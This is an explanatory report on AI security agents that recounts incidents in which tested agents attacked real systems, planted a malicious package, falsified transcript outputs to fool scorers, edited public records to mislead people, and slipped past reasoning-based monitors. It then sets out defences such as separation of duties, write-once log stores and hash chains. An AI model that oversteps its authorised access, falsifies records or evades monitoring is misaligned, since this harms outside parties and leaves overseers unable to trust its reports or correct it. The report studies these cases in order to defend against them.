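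All of these agents had instructions to break into something, and none was working as a security responder. The testers had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The incidents show what capable agents may do under pressure to finish a task, but not how often agents in a SOC would do the same.

### Four intrusions without concealment

Anthropic asked its models to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computer. It told them in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Four models attacked real systems in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

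Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the four incidents. It examined three of them closely but gave the fourth only a preliminary assessment. In one of the three, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but Anthropic does not treat this as concealment. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

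Instead, it attributes the incident to recklessness and biased reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

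Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the transcripts. Those that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Mythos 5 would therefore have got past a monitor, perhaps unintentionally, without changing it. The same could happen in a SOC if a reviewer trusted an agent's claim that a server was only a test machine.

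Reminders became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with an added statement of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if this reminder came just before its next action, but if it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction to leave logs alone, given at the start of a long investigation, may also weaken by the end.

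### False outputs in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software using a specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

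Impossible tasks prompted the agents to talk to each other. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. By Bouke's calculation, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as one that some model had. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the discussion.

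The agents had found a way to work out the answers without using the specified flaw. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false outputs. The agents could make a transcript show one command when they had run another. Preparing the deception left visible traces, but the entries that followed could be false. METR found only small, obvious tests of this ability, and no agent that had used false outputs on a larger scale to achieve a goal.

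OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR, however, found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a stored log, or it may be referring to different logs. Even an unchanged log can contain entries that were false when written, and tamper-evident logging would not reveal them.

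Agents also tried to remove evidence from earlier in their transcripts. Some edited or deleted log files in their own workspaces, although they usually realised that a scorer would probably use a different copy. METR examined the period up to 13 July and found no successful edit to the real transcripts. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control over more of OpenAI's systems, and METR did not investigate whether they had used it to alter records.

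The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR's searches missed at least one known case of tampering. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR found much less reasoning about hiding from people, although one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. In three to six transcripts, an agent considered telling a person what was happening, but none did. That result matters for a SOC that relies on agents to report each other's misconduct.

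OpenAI's own security monitoring continued to raise alerts. On 27 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. The delay was due more to missed warnings and gaps in monitoring coverage than to any agent silencing an alert.

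### An edited public record in the UK test

AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents access to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade its maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

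This is the clearest example in the three incidents of an agent altering a record to mislead people. The agent altered the record of its own public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, not AISI's log of the test. AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. Its security team discovered the problem when the agent's traffic through an anonymity network set off an alert. The unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

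### What sandbox tests measure

Newer models seem less likely to cross boundaries. After the intrusions, Anthropic built tests that recreated parts of them, including tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most likely to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In a simulation of its own incident, it took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

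These rates don't measure interference with monitoring. An agent that finds a stray password and uses it to finish a task has crossed a boundary but may have left every log intact. An agent that already has permission to edit detection rules could hide an attack without leaving its sandbox, so it could score 0% on tests like Anthropic's and still be dangerous in a SOC.

Results are harder to apply to real use when models suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. AISI could not be certain when the agents in its own incident understood that their actions were real.

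A model may be less careful in a test than in real use if it thinks its targets are imaginary, and more careful if it thinks someone is judging its conduct. A test could therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of trials, and crosses a boundary in 1% of those trials and 40% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 4.9%, which looks fairly safe. In real use, if it never suspected a test, it would cross boundaries about eight times as often.

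### Removing obstacles or avoiding scrutiny?

The incidents fit a fairly simple explanation, that agents remove whatever stops them from finishing their tasks. AISI concludes that its agents acted to complete the challenge, and Anthropic's models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise. In METR's transcripts, the agents' stated reasons for falsifying records always concerned the scorer. If this explanation is right, agents should interfere less often when their tasks are achievable and their limits are clear. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

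A more worrying explanation is that training teaches models to avoid scrutiny itself. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and that some of it earned rewards. A model rewarded for getting past a grader could learn to evade other kinds of oversight too.

Some details fit this explanation. The agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but not their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR suggests that training may have taught them to ignore the possibility that scorers would read their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. The agents may have learned which parts of their behaviour affect the score. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note, compared with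 13% otherwise, a difference Anthropic does not consider large.

The simpler explanation accounts for more of the evidence, because most of the tampering targeted a check that the agents expected to fail. But a scorer is also a form of oversight, so this evidence doesn't rule out the alternative. The evidence also comes partly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them.

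A better test would give an agent a task it could achieve, with monitoring that did not obstruct it and no sign that it was being evaluated. If the agent still interfered with the monitoring, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to avoid scrutiny. AISI's test partly met these conditions, since some agents had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended and still took unauthorised actions, but those actions did not target AISI's monitoring.

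### Why a security agent is a hard case

An ExploitGym agent has no legitimate reason to falsify an output, so an investigator who finds a false one knows something is wrong. A security agent, however, may have orders to tune rules, close alerts and reduce logging costs. Bouke counts an action as out of scope if it affects something outside what the operator has authorised. If a SOC authorises an agent to edit detection rules, a count of out-of-scope actions would therefore miss a harmful exclusion the agent adds to them.

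Security work also gives agents many chances to weaken monitoring. An agent may have to resolve an alert when the relevant logs no longer exist, or shorten a queue full of genuine attacks. These tasks can be as impossible as the ones in ExploitGym, but the agent can make them look finished by closing the alert or adding an exclusion.

Reviewing an agent's rule changes helps less when most of them are legitimate. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a month, two of them harmful, and a reviewer questions 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the legitimate ones. The reviewer would question about 12 changes, only about two of them harmful. If the agent were not supposed to edit rules at all, every change would be worth investigating.

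The difficulty is greatest when a rule detects the agent's own activity. At the payroll company, an agent investigating the clerk's account might search hundreds of mailboxes and sign-in records in a few minutes, much as an intruder would. If this sets off a rule, the alert is a false positive, and excluding the agent's account from the rule would be ordinary tuning. But the exclusion would also suppress the alert if someone later stole that account or the agent began reading mailboxes it had no reason to open. An agent trying to avoid scrutiny could make the same edit as one trying to reduce false alarms, and both could truthfully say that the alert was a false positive.

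## Can the records be kept out of the agent's reach?

If an agent edits a detection rule, the edit rarely shows whether the agent was reducing noise or hiding something. A SOC can make the agent's motive matter less by preventing any agent from changing a rule or a log on its own. Businesses used this safeguard, called separation of duties, long before computers. For example, the employee who approves a payment doesn't also send the money.

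### From payment approvals to audit logs

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson proposed that one mechanism should check every program's attempt to use protected data. Programs must not be able to bypass the mechanism or tamper with it, and it must be small enough to test thoroughly.

Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information in computers. Under least privilege, each program has only the permissions it needs for its job. Under separation of privilege, a sensitive action requires two keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so deceiving one keyholder is not enough. They also considered recording break-ins instead of preventing them, but noted that this rarely worked in computers, partly because a clever attacker could undo records stored inside the system.

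In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson turned the controls of commercial bookkeeping into rules for software. Only certified programs could change important data, and each had to log enough for someone to reconstruct what it had done. The log was append-only, meaning it accepted new entries but no changes to old ones. Whoever certified a program was not allowed to run it.

NIST's security catalogue, which American federal agencies must apply, includes both separation of duties and log protection. Under control AC-5, an organisation must identify duties that need separating and set permissions accordingly. For example, staff who manage access should not also manage audit logs. AU-9 covers protecting logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Its optional additions include storing logs on a physically separate system, letting only a few privileged users manage them,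 and requiring two people to authorise actions such as deletion. NIST includes separate storage in its baseline for high-impact systems, but two-person authorisation is in none of its baselines.

AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals. A SOC could divide its analysts' duties correctly and still let one agent both edit rules and change the log, so it should treat each agent as an individual too.

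Even separate accounts may not be enough when both belong to agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis of how agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. If the agent that proposes a rule change can also instruct the agent that approves it, an attacker only has to deceive the first one.

### A log store that the responder cannot change

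The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American partners recommend a repository-first design, in which every source sends its logs to a central repository and the SIEM pulls recent entries from it. They suggest placing the repository and the SIEM in a separate part of the network, such as one that lets in only log traffic. But they acknowledge that putting a SOAR platform there too may limit what it can fix, since a playbook can't isolate a laptop it can't reach.

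A company can avoid this conflict by isolating the records and leaving the responder outside. At the payroll clerk's company, the design could work like this:

1. Each laptop, server and cloud service sends its log entries to the repository as soon as it writes them. The account it uses can add entries but can't change or delete them.
2. The repository keeps the originals in write-once storage, which refuses changes until the retention period ends. Its administrators don't run the SIEM or the responder.
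3. The SIEM copies recent entries, and the responder searches that copy with read-only permission.
4. To lock an account or isolate a laptop, the responder sends a request to a separate program, the policy gate. The gate checks the request against fixed rules, records it in the repository and carries it out with credentials that the responder never sees.
5. To change a detection rule, the responder submits the new text. A detection engineer reviews it, and a deployment program with its own account installs it.

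If the responder rebuilt the clerk's laptop, it would erase only the local copy of the logs already sent. If a software fault or an intruder damaged the SIEM's copy, the SOC could restore it from the originals.

Companies that can't easily redesign an existing SIEM can have each source send one copy to the SIEM and another to the repository.

The separation depends on details that a diagram can easily leave out, such as how the repository's administrators sign in. If they use the same sign-in service as everyone else, a responder that can reset passwords could take over one of their accounts, and one that can only lock accounts could still shut them out. The administrators therefore need accounts on a system that the responder can't manage.

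The repository also has to enforce its own permissions, because an agent's internal restrictions may fail along with the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied four popular general-purpose agents. All four enforced file access limits at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text processing might get past the limits too.

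Keeping credentials away from the agent has a similar purpose. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for agents at a healthcare technology company in which a separate program adds the secret key to each request. An attacker who took control of an agent could send requests through that program but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

A small company with a single administrator could pay an outside provider to hold the repository, and give the account that can delete logs to someone outside the IT team, such as the finance director.

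This design protects entries only after they reach the repository, so the SOC still needs checks for missing logs.

### Approving the exact change

Dividing a rule change between two identities only works if the deployment program installs the same text that the engineer approved. Jing's system initially failed to ensure this. In that system, a planner proposes actions, a policy gate judges them, an executor carries them out and an auditor reviews the log. The gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it.

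In a test of seven versions of this attack, two deleted a decoy file. None of the seven ran after Jing tied each approval to a hash of the exact file, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits it. Across 31 attacks on the approval process, rechecking the hash just before execution raised the share of attacks that failed from 61% to 90%.

Approvals were also reusable at first, so an agent could repeat an approved action. For example, an agent approved to add one exclusion could add it again after an engineer had removed it. Jing made each approval valid only once.

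The approval also needs a record that the agent didn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a company requires a person to approve each email with an attachment that an agent sends to an outside address. For one such email, the agent's log shows only that the agent's own interface recorded a user's confirmation in the chat window. The separate server that issues approvals has no record of approving the email, so it broke the policy.

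### What separation costs

Jing measured how well the four-part system stopped 117 disguised dangerous commands, and how often it blocked 54 legitimate tasks.

| Set-up | Dangerous commands that got through | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs commands directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system, with approvals tied to the exact file | 30.8% | 0% |
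| Full system inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox provided much of the protection and was responsible for every blocked task. It allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did, so the gate approved some tasks that the sandbox then refused. A company could prevent some of these refusals by making the two sets of limits match.

These figures come partly from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. That is close to the predicted rate, but they were not the five commands the model had predicted. One deleted a decoy file on another drive without any warning. This gap would matter to a SOC because a log store has to block deletions as well as edits.

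Jing also asked three language models to judge such commands, with instructions to require explicit approval for anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let 89.8% of the disguised commands through, and GPT-6 Astra let all of them through. However, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that the same agent would grant it. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers, so a SOC with an independent approver could block more of these commands.

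When two programs wrote to the log at once, it lost 9.7% of the records without warning, and with eight programs it lost 31.3%. Making each program wait its turn stopped the losses in the tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Searches also slowed as the log grew. With 50,000 entries, finding the oldest one took 0.68 seconds, later reduced to 0.23. Jing estimates that a system judging a few hundred actions a day would reach 50,000 entries in a month or two.

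Jing designed both the system and the tests, and ran them on a single Windows computer. Jing also assumed that the agent could not change the gate, its policy or the log. That assumption failed once, in a run without the sandbox, when two commands reached the live system through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file. A SOC that thinks its log store is out of the agent's reach should look for similar administrative connections.

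### How a hash chain exposes changes

Write-once storage prevents changes to old entries. A hash chain lets people detect changes, which is useful if they don't fully trust the storage or whoever runs it. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different texts that give the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

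Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text.

This example uses simple arithmetic in place of a real hash function. Each entry has a number, which is added to 7 times the previous hash, and the last two digits of the sum become the new hash. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0. Suppose an agent's log contains three entries, and someone changes the second from "added an exclusion" (45) to "read a rule" (46).

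| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locked the clerk's account | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Added an exclusion | 45, changed to 46 | 29 | 30 |
| 3. Closed an alert | 30 | 33 | 40 |

If the old hashes are still in the file, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 30 instead of 29 and knows that something has changed. Correcting only that hash would not hide the change, because entry 3's hash would no longer match. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can replace both hashes, and the false log will pass every check.

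Storing a copy of the latest hash where the agent can't reach it solves this problem. If the SOC has stored 33, it can tell that the rewritten log, which ends in 40, is false. One short value can protect every entry before it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested whether hashes could reveal tampering in a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing changes to the final entry because no later hash depended on it. Storing a combined hash for every 100 entries revealed all the changes. Neither method could detect a complete replacement log with valid hashes, but comparing that log with outside copies of the original hashes exposed it every time.

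With all these protections, the median time to record an action rose from 20 to 48 microseconds, and storage per action from 272 to 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the outside copies on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost network. A public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without first agreeing on a record-keeper they both trust. For a company that is only auditing itself, they consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient.

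Log entries are less well protected until the SOC next copies a hash outside the agent's reach. If the agent takes one action a second and the SOC copies a hash every 100 actions, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of log entries.

Forward integrity, which Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described in 1997, can protect entries during that gap. The logging program uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each entry. At regular intervals, or after every entry, it replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one:

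*K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ)

An auditor who keeps the first key somewhere safe can calculate all the later ones and check every tag. Suppose the key changes after each entry and an intruder breaks in at entry 50. The intruder finds *K*₅₀ and can forge entries from then on, but can't work backwards to *K*₄₉. If the intruder deleted an earlier entry, it would leave a gap in the numbering that they couldn't fill with a valid replacement.

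Tagging log entries with a secret key that is regularly replaced, and deleting each old key, protects old records from someone who breaks in later. It is much less useful against an agent that has controlled the logging program from the start, because the agent could keep the old keys or attach valid tags to false entries. The logging program therefore has to run outside the agent's control.

### Entries that nobody wrote

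A hash chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out of the log.

If an agent writes the same log whether a person approved every email or some went out without approval, no check of the log alone can establish which happened. Signatures and outside copies of hashes don't help, since the agent supplies the same entries in both cases.

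In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues used aider, a coding agent, to demonstrate the problem. They added a hash chain to the log written by aider's harness, the program that runs tools for the model and records what happens. They then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and record an invented sentence in 14 others. Checking the hash chain revealed nothing wrong with any of the 28 logs, but a separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed all 28.

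A harness can also omit log entries without any tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, another coding agent, left out tool requests that the model had made. For example, when the model requested several tools at once, the harness rejected the request with an instruction to call one at a time, but recorded neither the request nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that only the harness wrote the log in each of the 16 agent frameworks they examined.

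Reading a log carefully for signs of tampering is a poor substitute for keeping an independent record. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and asked models and people to spot the altered ones. The model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

Comparing each log with the separate log worked much better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. But in an earlier test, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added more exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. A SOC would need similar exceptions for each of its log formats, and someone other than the responder would have to approve them.

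What the second log records also matters. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues made the harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in the harness's own log. The log of traffic with the model then contained the same false statement. A separate record of the programs that had run revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

An independent record can reveal discrepancies that checks on an agent's own log miss. In Zhao's example, an email agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, lists four from the agent's account.

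The gateway's record shows that someone sent a fourth email, but not that the agent did. A person may have used the same account, the log may have lost an entry, or the agent may have sent the email without logging it. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows which program connected to the gateway. A SOC is less likely to face this uncertainty if it gives each responder an account that no person or other program uses.

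Some of a responder's actions never pass through a gateway. When the responder closes an alert, the SIEM is the natural system to keep a second record, unless both are parts of the same product. Zhao advises buyers who are told that logs are "tamper-proof" to ask which record the agent does not write.

### Who watches the auditing agent?

The healthcare technology company that Maiti describes used an AI agent to check its other agents. The company had nine agents on separate machines, and the auditing agent, called Tony, could log in to every machine. It looked for exposed passwords, loose file permissions and inconsistent security settings, and helped fix what it found.

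Tony's first audit, on 11 March 2026, found four serious problems, including 12 secret keys in one agent's start-up file. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day. But Maiti acknowledges that Tony's access also made it the most valuable target in the fleet. An attacker who took control of it could log in to every machine. Tony also read files that the other agents could edit, so one compromised agent might have planted text in them for Tony to read.

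The company restricted Tony's cloud account and recorded its administrative actions in a Google Cloud log that Tony could not change or delete, but Tony could still change how audit logs were configured. Google Cloud doesn't let customers turn off the log of administrative changes, but it does let them choose whether to record most access to data. An attacker controlling Tony might therefore have been able to stop some future records without altering existing ones. The administrative log should show that change, but this only helps if someone other than Tony sees it.

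Adding another agent to watch Tony would create another valuable target. Maiti suggests separating the part that scans from the part that makes repairs, or using an ordinary scanner instead of an agent. Many of Tony's checks, such as whether everyone can read a password file, need no judgement. A fixed program with read-only access could run them and send the results to a person. It would find only the problems it was programmed to look for, but planted text couldn't make it do anything else. It could also be small enough to test thoroughly, as Anderson requires.

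### What governments require

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued this guidance jointly, and CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. It is not legally binding.

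In one of the agencies' examples, an agent installs security updates and can change files across a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. With a repository-first design, the agent would have deleted only local copies of logs already sent to the repository.

In another example, an attacker takes over a purchasing agent's permissions and uses them to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. Protecting those logs would preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to notice that the payments were fraudulent.

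Taken literally, the agencies' advice on low-risk tasks would rule out letting an agent isolate an important server or change log settings. Some products already on sale let agents do more than this advice allows, at least when customers permit it.

The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. In the version adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 also require providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

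These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate.

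Most security responders will probably fall outside these rules. The Act covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A responder that also evaluates employees' behaviour might still count as high-risk, because employment is one of the listed areas.

Article 12 does not require logs to be kept out of an agent's reach, even for high-risk systems. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, and Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. More detailed European and international standards on AI logging were close to approval in September 2026.
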